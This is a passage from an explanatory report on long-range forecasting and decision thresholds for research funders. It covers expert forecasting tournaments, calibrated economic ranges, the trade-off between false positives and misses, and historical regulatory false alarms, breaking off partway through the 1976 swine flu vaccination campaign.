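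Following Treisman's explanation, funders can ask several specialists separately what would have to happen for a long-range forecast to come true before they rely on it. If the specialists give much the same short list of conditions, the subject may be more like nuclear weapons than borders, and funders can also monitor those conditions.

### How far the results extend

Tetlock and colleagues say they designed their study to favour the forecasters. They chose slow-moving subjects with low base rates to find out whether long-range forecasting was possible at all, and the period they studied was fairly calm. The groups were small, and the 25-year results for nuclear weapons depend on only three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

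The probability scale was also crude. It went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and participants had to round anything below 5 per cent down to zero. As a result, 65 per cent of forecasts were zero. This hardly affects the Brier scores, but it makes the study a poor guide to rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a million may determine whether a subject is worth studying.

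Because history could have gone differently, Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had built one too, everyone's scores got much worse and the specialists' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

A more basic limit is that the researchers supplied the questions, so the participants did not have to think of Pakistan themselves. A funder searching for candidates often has to think of the possibility first. The participants also predicted only whether an event would happen, not how much it would matter.

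Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them to estimate how accuracy might decline beyond 25 years. On borders, both groups would do no better after about 50 years than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. The nuclear specialists are projected to do much better than that even at 100 years. But these projections extrapolate a long way from three data points, and answering 50 per cent is a weak strategy for rare events. Over 25 years, always predicting no change would have beaten it on both subjects.

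The study also found a common mistake that is easier to correct. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is about 41 per cent. Most participants who gave a five-year forecast of 10 per cent or more gave longer-range forecasts that were too low by this standard, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it. A funder can show forecasters this calculation and ask whether they expect the risk to fall over time, since there is sometimes a good reason to.

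### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more recent test with many more people, although its results so far cover only about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions.

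The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares several forecasts with what happened. The figures for hydrogen and carbon capture are medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
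| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Overall, specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

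A rule that always predicts no change can score well and still be useless for choosing research targets. It never picks a target, so its false-positive rate and hit rate are both zero. Funders who compare forecasters by average accuracy should also check how each one did on the few questions where something surprising happened.

In this tournament, many of the surprises were about AI. Participants underestimated how well language models would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across those tests and the Mathematical Olympiad, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 per cent and superforecasters 10 per cent. Faster progress in AI would improve all four results together, so these errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

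*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises an experiment in forecasting AI performance on tests, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in the first year. By the second, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. This suggests that specialists may learn faster from feedback in their own field, though two years of results are limited evidence.

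Funders can't correct for this by assuming that every technology will advance faster than experts expect. Participants overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, and the specialists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'.

Combining forecasts is a safer way to improve them. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasts, and that averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging cancels random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI.

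### Whose long-range forecasts deserve trust?

Forecasts of this century's risks can't be fully checked until 2100, so the Institute looked at whether the tournament participants who were most accurate in the short run had different expectations for the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

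Accurate and inaccurate short-run forecasters had similar views about the long run, so listening only to the accurate ones would barely change the estimate. This does not show that accurate forecasters know nothing about the long run. The measure of accuracy was also rough, because it came from 38 questions, many of which a simple rule could answer. A weak link between short-run skill and long-run views could easily have gone unnoticed.

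Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long run, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not unusual. If the two sides expect similar things over the next few years, events in those years will do little to settle their disagreement.

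Tetlock's 1997 group shows a related problem. They also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. On the questions still open, the two groups gave nearly the same answers, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't change the estimate. The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

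Track records seem more useful within one subject. The nuclear specialists were more accurate than generalists in 5-year forecasts of which countries would build a bomb, and they were still more accurate in 25-year forecasts, where the causes were probably much the same. A funder has some reason to trust a virologist's 20-year forecast about influenza if her 5-year forecasts about influenza have been good, but her record is a much weaker guide to her forecasts about a kind of pandemic that has never happened.

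The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Until then, the Institute cannot say whether the people who made good three-year forecasts also made good eight-year ones.

AI systems may soon compete seriously with human forecasters. In a more recent survey by the Institute, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters' 2024 benchmark by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. An accurate system could give a funder cheap forecasts for thousands of candidates, but scoring its 25-year forecasts would still mean waiting 25 years. Testing it on old questions would not easily solve this, because its training data may reveal the answers, as in BackTrend.

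### Reliable ranges without accurate predictions

Economists have much longer records, so they can test predicted ranges as well as single predictions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple statistical models on ten economic quantities, including growth, inflation and interest rates. They used 136 data series in total, covering 7 to 18 countries for each quantity, and most of the series go back to the 1870s.

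Each model used the first 48 years of a series, for example 1871 to 1918, to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The test then moved forward a year and repeated the process until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68 per cent of the time. A model is well calibrated if its ranges contain the true average about that often, even if the middle of the range is usually wrong.

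The best model depended on how a quantity behaves. Economic growth tends to return to a typical level after a good or bad year. A good model for such quantities was the simple one that Scheffer and colleagues used to explain slow recovery, in which part of each deviation carries over to the next year. Interest rates can drift for decades without returning to any fixed level. The best model for such quantities was a *random walk*, which uses the current level as its forecast and assumes that future changes add up.

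The table shows the share of outcomes that fell within the range. This share should be 68 per cent. Each figure is the median across many series, and the brackets show the middle half of the results.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities that return to a typical level | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Quantities that drift | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

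The ranges were fairly reliable at 10 years. At 25 years, the medians were still close to 68 per cent, but results varied more between series, especially for quantities that drift. Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated at 50 years.

These ranges can work partly because averages are easier to predict than single years. If yearly shocks are independent, with standard deviation *s*, the average over *h* years has a standard deviation of *s*/√*h*, because good and bad years partly cancel out. A 25-year average varies about 63 per cent as much as a 10-year one. For a random walk, the average's standard deviation grows with *h*, to roughly *s*√(*h*/3), so a range for the next 25 years must be about one and a half times as wide as one for the next 10.

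Forecast ranges can be much too wide or too narrow if they come from the wrong model. When Lunsford and West applied the random walk to quantities that return to a typical level, its 10-year ranges contained the outcome 95 per cent of the time, but they were more than six times as wide as those of the simplest model, which treats each year as an independent draw around a fixed average. For quantities that drift, the simplest model's 10-year ranges contained the outcome only 13 per cent of the time. Producing calibrated ranges therefore requires some agreement about how the system works, which is often missing under deep uncertainty.

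Even 150 years of data provide few separate tests of a long-range forecast. After the first 48 years, each series contains at most ten non-overlapping 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. The 50-year results could have been quite different if the two world wars had happened at other times.

Ranges can still help in questioning an official forecast. In an earlier comparison, Lunsford and West (2023) found that the top of their 68 per cent random-walk range for America's long-term interest rate was 3.7 per cent, while the central projection of the Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension system, was 4.1 per cent. The gap gives officials a reason to explain why they expected a higher rate than the historical record suggested. It does not prove their figure wrong, since a 68 per cent range should miss the actual rate about one time in three.

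A research funder could use the same method for background quantities with long records, such as growth in the population that a disease might affect. The method won't work for a compound first detected last year, because it has no history from which to calculate a range.

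## How many false positives should a search accept?

A search should accept false positives as long as the important candidates it finds are worth more than the effort it wastes. If missing an important candidate is fifty times as bad as pursuing a false positive, a funder should pursue every candidate with more than about a 2 per cent chance of mattering, even though nearly all the candidates close to that threshold will fail. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Better forecasts help a funder judge whether a candidate is above the threshold, but the threshold depends on how bad each error is.

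### Where to draw the line

Suppose a water agency has detected a new compound in a river and thinks there is a probability *p* that it harms fish. A full study costs £100,000. If the compound is harmless, that money is wasted, and this is the cost of a false positive. If the compound is harmful, ignoring it leaves the agency £5 million worse off than paying for the study and acting in time, and this is the cost of a miss.

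Studying the compound has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Ignoring it has an expected loss of *p* times the cost of a miss. Studying is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which means:

*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

With costs of 1 and 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If the agency studied 51 compounds that were all exactly at the threshold, it would expect to waste a total of £5 million on 50 of them and save £5 million on the other. Fifty false positives out of 51 would look bad in an annual report, but the agency would break even. If the compounds were even slightly above the threshold, it would expect to save more than it wasted.

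Doctors have used the same reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The failure rate of 50 in 51 applies only to candidates right at the threshold. Most candidates a search picks are above it, some far above. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be cancerous. In the example, 95 per cent of patients with an undetected cancer would die or suffer serious harm, compared with 15 per cent of those with a detected cancer and 5 per cent of those who have needless surgery.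 Missing a cancer is therefore 80 points worse than detecting it, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 per cent. But 64 per cent of the patients above this threshold had cancer, compared with 41 per cent of all patients in the group.

The formula can also be used to infer a funder's implied values from the threshold it uses. A funder who rejects every candidate with less than a 20 per cent chance of mattering is acting as if a miss were only four times as bad as a wasted study. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this reverse engineering and point out that it reveals the values that would justify a threshold, which may not be the reasons anyone had for choosing it. For example, the funder may have copied the threshold from the previous year.

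### Accuracy and caution

A search can make fewer false positives by becoming more accurate or more cautious, but more caution also means more misses. Signal detection theory separates accuracy from caution. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets set it out for their field in a 1966 textbook.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory using the eye disease glaucoma. Eyes with glaucoma usually have higher internal pressure than healthy eyes, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The less the ranges overlap, the greater the test's *discriminating power*. The *criterion* is the pressure at which the doctor diagnoses the disease. Each criterion gives one point on the ROC curve, and discriminating power determines how high the curve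 lies.

Suppose the water agency has 200 new compounds, of which 10 are harmful, but it doesn't know which. It has a cheap screen that gives each compound a hazard score based on its chemical structure. With a lenient criterion, the screen has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. With a strict one, the rates are 42 and 3 per cent. Only the cut-off differs, so the screen's discriminating power is the same. The table also includes studying every compound and studying none. One unit of cost is the cost of one wasted study.

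| | Harmful compounds found | False positives | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient screen | 8 | 38 | 2 | 138 | 48 |
| Strict screen | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 296 | 35 |
| Study everything | 10 | 190 | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Study nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 500 | 50 |

When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the lenient screen is much better, even though 38 of its 46 picks are wrong. The strict screen is more precise but does worse than studying all 200 compounds. When a miss is only 5 times as bad, the strict screen is better, and the lenient one is barely better than studying none of the compounds. The lenient screen finds 3.8 more harmful compounds than the strict one but leads to about 32 more wasted studies, so the two are equally good when a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false positive.

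Neither of these cut-offs is necessarily the best one. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best, which multiplies the odds against a candidate by the ratio of the costs. With *b* as the base rate, the agency should study a compound if its score has:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio of a score is how much more common that score is among harmful compounds than among harmless ones. If 10 of 200 compounds are harmful, there are 19 harmless compounds for each harmful one. If a miss also costs 50 times as much as a false positive, the agency should study compounds with a ratio above 19 × 1/50, or 0.38. A ratio between 0.38 and 1 is evidence that a compound is harmless, but the agency should still study it because the evidence is too weak to bring the probability of harm below 2 per cent.

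If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this cut-off gives a hit rate of about 92 per cent and a false-positive rate of 39 per cent. The agency would study 84 compounds, about 75 of them harmless, at a total cost of 114. Even the lenient screen was too strict, but when a miss costs 5, the best cut-off is close to the strict one.

A search that gets better at telling good targets from bad can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 breast X-rays, first in their usual way and months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, this meant finding 80 per cent of cancers instead of 67. The radiologists could instead have kept finding 67 per cent and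 cut the false-positive rate from 20 to 8 per cent.

Swets and colleagues add that these gains may have shrunk since the experiment, because a new needle biopsy made suspicious results easier to check. A false positive then did less harm, so doctors probably moved to a more lenient criterion, where the two curves are closer together. Similarly, if a new laboratory method halves the price of a study, research funders may find that candidates not worth pursuing last year are worth pursuing now.

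### Adding a second test

The agency could give the 46 compounds on its lenient list a second test before paying for full studies, for instance by exposing fish embryos to each one. Suppose this test has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, and its errors are independent of the screen's. It would flag about 7 of the 8 harmful compounds and about 4 of the 38 harmless ones, raising precision from 17 to 65 per cent. The resulting list would contain more harmful compounds and fewer false positives than the strict screen's.

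When a miss costs 5, the second test cuts the total cost from 48 to about 18, before counting the price of the test. But when a miss costs 50, the total rises from 138 to 144. The test saves the agency about 34 wasted studies but makes it miss 0.8 more harmful compounds on average, and at 50 each those misses outweigh the savings. A compound from the list that fails the second test still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being harmful, so when a miss costs 50 the agency should study it anyway.

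*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test replaces the single threshold with two, and that testing is useful only for candidates whose probability of mattering lies between them. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify action, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not justify dropping the candidate. If the test itself is free, the range for the fish-embryo test is about 0.2 to 15 per cent when a miss is weighted at 50, and about 2 to 64 per cent when it is weighted at 5. The compounds on the lenient list average 17 per cent, which is just above the first range and within the second.

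A second test therefore works best when the first screen is more lenient than it would be on its own. If the agency gives the second test to the 84 compounds that pass the best single cut-off, about 8 harmful and 8 harmless ones pass both stages. With a miss costing as much as 50 full studies, the total cost, excluding the second test, falls from 114 to about 93. The second test therefore saves money if it costs less than about a quarter of a full study per compound.

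All these gains depend on the two tests making different mistakes. The fish-embryo test would wrongly flag 19 of the 190 harmless compounds as toxic. If its errors are independent of the screen's, only about 4 of those 19 are on the lenient list. In the worst case, the screen makes the same mistakes, so all 19 are on the list and the agency is left with 19 false positives instead of 4. If both tests miss the same kind of poison, the process will also look better than it is, because the second test will confirm nearly everything the first one found and nobody will notice what both missed.

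Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its effect. A funder can make a second check more independent by using a different method, fresh samples and people who haven't seen the first score.

### The smoke detector principle

Many of the body's defences seem to have evolved with a lenient criterion for responding. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that fear, pain, vomiting and coughing often occur when there is no danger because a false alarm does little harm and a failure to respond can be fatal. For the same reason, people put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn toast.

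In his example, someone hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running always works, it is worth running whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. The agency's formula gives the same threshold. A false alarm wastes 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion loses the equivalent of 9,900 more than running from it, so the threshold is 100/(100 + 9,900).

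Nesse concludes from this that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms, but, as with the agency's compounds, that is true only of responses at the threshold.

Nesse assumes that the response uses few resources and gives complete protection. Research often doesn't give complete protection, because a study may reach the wrong answer or governments may ignore it. If studying a harmful compound prevented the damage only one time in ten, the agency's threshold would rise from 2 to about 20 per cent. Funders who justify research on unlikely threats by the size of the possible disaster should therefore also consider how likely a study is to prevent it.

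The principle also explains why cutting false alarms can seem harmless for a while. Nesse notes that doctors can often relieve a cough or a fever safely, because the response was stronger than the patient needed, but suppressing a cough after surgery occasionally causes pneumonia. A new director who cancels the agency's least promising studies will probably see no harm for years, and may conclude that the studies were pointless.

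*Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* reports that automatic systems accounted for 42.7 per cent of false fire alarms in Poland in 2021, but only 1.3 per cent of real ones. To judge whether these systems are too sensitive, we would also need to know how much a call-out costs and how much damage an early alarm prevents.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

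Scientists who test many hypotheses at once often use a much stricter standard. They limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of claimed discoveries that are wrong, or roughly one minus the precision. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced a simple way to keep this rate below a chosen limit.

Their method uses *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. To keep the false discovery rate at or below *q* across *m* tests, a researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which:

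*p*-value ≤ (position in the list / *m*) × *q*

The researcher then accepts that result and every one before it. Benjamini and Hochberg applied this method to a trial of two heart attack treatments that made 15 comparisons of patients' outcomes. The four smallest *p*-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for a reduction in deaths. An older method, which limits the chance of even one false claim to 5 per cent, requires every *p*-value to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and so rejects the fourth result. The new method accepts it because its threshold for the fourth result is 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013.

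The original proof assumes the tests are independent. *False discovery rate*, a paper on claims of detection, notes that later work extended the proof to positively correlated tests, and that a version of the method that allows any kind of correlation finds fewer real effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommended their approach for screening chemicals as possible drugs, because too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing. This is a good reason to set a limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. Choosing *q* involves an implicit judgement about the harm of a false discovery relative to the benefit of a true one. *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing* (Bickel, 2002) makes that judgement explicit. Limiting false discoveries to 5 per cent requires at least 19 true discoveries for each false one on average, though the least certain discoveries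 on the list can have a more than 5 per cent chance of being false. Applying the 5 per cent limit to every discovery individually would mean treating the harm of one false discovery as equal to the benefit of 19 true ones.

The agency, however, should accept many more false positives, because finding one harmful compound is worth 50 wasted studies. If it allowed no more than 5 per cent of its picks to be wrong, it would have to require such an extreme score that it would find fewer than one in a hundred of the harmful compounds. About 89 per cent of the picks on its best list are false positives. A 5 per cent limit may suit a journal deciding which results to publish as established, but it is too strict for an early search for things worth investigating. The agency could still use a false discovery rate to predict how much work it is sending to the next stage, if it chose a limit that reflected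 how it weighs missed compounds against wasted studies.

### Limited money and attention

The threshold formula treats each candidate separately, as if the agency could always pay for one more study. Suppose it can afford only 20. It should study the 20 compounds most likely to be harmful, which would give it about 6 harmful ones and 14 false positives. The twentieth compound would have about a 13 per cent chance of being harmful, so the budget raises the threshold from 2 to about 13 per cent.

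A false positive now wastes £100,000 and also takes a study away from another compound that might be harmful. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about hospitals with long waiting lists, where patients who don't need specialist care delay treatment for those who do. The gap between the two thresholds also supports a bigger budget, because the agency is turning away compounds with nearly a 13 per cent chance of being harmful when a 2 per cent chance would justify the price of a study.

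An agency's staff may run out of attention before it runs out of money. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to respond more slowly or stop responding. Suppose the staff carefully investigate every compound on the strict list, but only half of those on the lenient list because it is so much longer. They would then find 4 harmful compounds from the lenient list, the same number as from the strict one, and would waste about 19 studies instead of 6. If a miss costs 50, the lenient list remains better only when they investigate more than about 56 per cent of it.

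Trust is harder to include in the formula, in which every false alarm is equally harmful. A town that has had nine needless warnings about its drinking water may ignore the tenth. This is mainly a problem for public warnings, since a laboratory can study 75 harmless compounds without alarming the public. Estimating how often warnings have damaged trust in practice requires historical evidence.

Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds at once when several actions of increasing strength are possible. The agency might look up the literature on any compound with a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, begin a full study at 5 per cent, and warn the public only above 60 per cent. Each threshold would reflect the consequences of a wrong decision at that step, including any loss of trust.

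### When the costs and base rate are guesses

Under deep uncertainty, the agency doesn't know that 10 of its compounds are harmful or that a miss costs 50. The table shows how the best policy changes as these two figures vary, with the same screen and 200 compounds.

| Harmful compounds among the 200 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Study about 1 (false-positive rate 0.4%) | Study about 22 (11%) |
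| 10 | Study about 15 (5%) | Study about 84 (39%) |
| 40 | Study about 72 (24%) | Study about 159 (75%) |

The best false-positive rate ranges from less than 1 per cent to 75 per cent, so no single rate could be right for every search. Kaivanto and Steel found a similar spread for tuberculosis tests. They applied a 1971 American estimate, that a false positive is 1/400 as bad as a miss, to three populations, using the same fairly weak test for each.

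| | People with tuberculosis, per 10,000 | Best false-positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania | 12 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 87 | 78% | 96% |

Kaivanto and Steel assumed equal costs in all three places to isolate the effect of the base rate. The threshold probability depends only on those costs, so it is about 0.25 per cent in each place, but it takes less evidence to bring a patient up to that probability where the disease is more common. Real costs would differ between countries.

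They also acknowledge that costs are especially hard to estimate in science. Researchers may not foresee how people will use a result, and another study of a familiar question may matter less than the first study of a new one. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people how many false positives they would tolerate to find one real case, then setting a range of thresholds from the highest and lowest answers. A funder can then limit debate to the candidates that fall within that range.

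If the agency thinks a miss is equally likely to cost 5 or 50, it should use the average, 27.5, because its expected losses rise in proportion to the cost of a miss. The threshold is then about 3.5 per cent, much closer to the 2 per cent for a cost of 50 than to the 17 per cent for a cost of 5. An agency that plans for 5 when the true cost is 50 loses about 136 more than it had to, compared with about 45 more if it plans for 50 when the true cost is 5.

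This is a reasonable argument for leaning towards leniency, but it is easy to abuse, because an average depends heavily on the largest figure anyone proposes. If one adviser persuades the agency that there is a 10 per cent chance that a miss costs 5,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the agency could end up studying nearly everything because of one guess. Anyone who proposes such a figure should have to explain what the damage would be and how a study would prevent it.

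The base rate is easier to check in principle, by studying a few rejected candidates chosen at random, but a small sample is little help when important candidates are rare. The lenient screen rejects 154 compounds, of which 2 are harmful. If the agency studied 20 of the rejects at random, it would have about a 76 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with up to 15 per cent of the rejects being harmful, far above the 2 per cent that would make them worth studying.

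## How common and how costly have false alarms been?

Researchers have confirmed very few cases in which a government regulated a danger that did not exist. The best-known search confirmed only four of 88 alleged cases. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The epidemic never came, and the campaign cost more than $200 million and apparently caused a rare nerve disease in some recipients. But the search doesn't show how often warnings are false, because it covered only alleged overreactions and counted a case only if later science had largely ruled out the danger.

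### The argument over precaution

The search grew out of a dispute about the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious or irreversible danger before they have strong proof of it. German scientists and officials developed the principle in the 1970s, while trying to work out what was killing the country's forests. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats. This is much less demanding than a duty to prevent every possible harm, because governments can still weigh the evidence and the cost.

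People took precautions like this long before the precautionary principle had a name. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow recommended removing the handle of a water pump he suspected of spreading cholera. Most medical experts rejected his theory, but if he had been wrong, local people would only have had to fetch their water from somewhere else. Critics of the principle worry more about false alarms that do real damage. They argue that governments would regulate many minor or imaginary risks and lose the benefits of whatever they restricted.

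The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards, such as asbestos and overfishing, whose early warnings were missed. The editors also wanted to include false positives and asked industry representatives for examples, but found none suitable. Some people recommended *Facts versus fears*, an American publication with about 25 examples. After a closer look, the people who had recommended it declined an invitation to submit the strongest half-dozen.

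### How the 88 cases were sorted

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more widely, checking the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases they found came from a handful of publications, and *Facts versus fears* was a source for 28 of the cases.

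Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter they wrote for the Agency in 2013, list every case and explain how they judged it. A case was a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions:

- regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk, and took measures to reduce it;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk.

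They took "high confidence" from a climate science scale, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. They counted bans, restrictions and warning labels as measures, but not decisions to study a risk further. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then research journals. When expert panels disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that a case was a false positive.

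| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The evidence supports the danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
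| False positive | The case met both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites show how a trade-off differs from a false alarm. They prevent botulism, a rare, often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials lowered the amount allowed in bacon and required producers to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the harmful chemicals, and producers could still prevent botulism.

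Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle, because so few of the 88 cases met their definition of a false positive.

### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research suggested that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to people, which nobody could have known at the time.

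Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe, and American regulators began approving more uses in 1983. Hansen and Tickner think this false positive did little harm, because producers could make food safer in other ways, such as better hygiene. They may be underestimating the harm. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, and nobody knows how many people fell ill in the meantime from food that irradiation would have made safe.

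The third case concerned southern corn leaf blight, which had devastated American corn in 1970. The Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more corn planted in case the disease returned. It returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Unlike the other two cases, the blight and swine flu were real diseases that could have done great harm. If forecasters give an epidemic a 20 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, their forecast may still have been right. Counting such cases as false positives will make some reasonable decisions look like mistakes.

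### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after taking part in a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic:

- New strains had typically appeared at low levels late in one flu season and returned as epidemics in the next.
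- Major epidemics seemed to come every 11 years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968.
- Another theory held that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and almost 60 had passed since 1918.
- No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

In March most members of the government's advisory committee on vaccines favoured vaccinating the population as soon as possible. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared, because he was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people. The minutes record no real discussion of this idea. According to some accounts, a few members discussed it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began.

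David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended that the government buy 200 million doses and let the states organise vaccination. White House budget officials asked how likely the virus was to return, how serious an epidemic would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with him. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met the country's leading experts, who voted unanimously for the campaign, although many of them felt he had already made up his mind. He immediately asked Congress for $135 million. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

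Before the campaign began, two studies suggested that the virus was less dangerous than officials feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed symptoms, all minor. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. An American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Scientists on the programme knew of the British results but went ahead.

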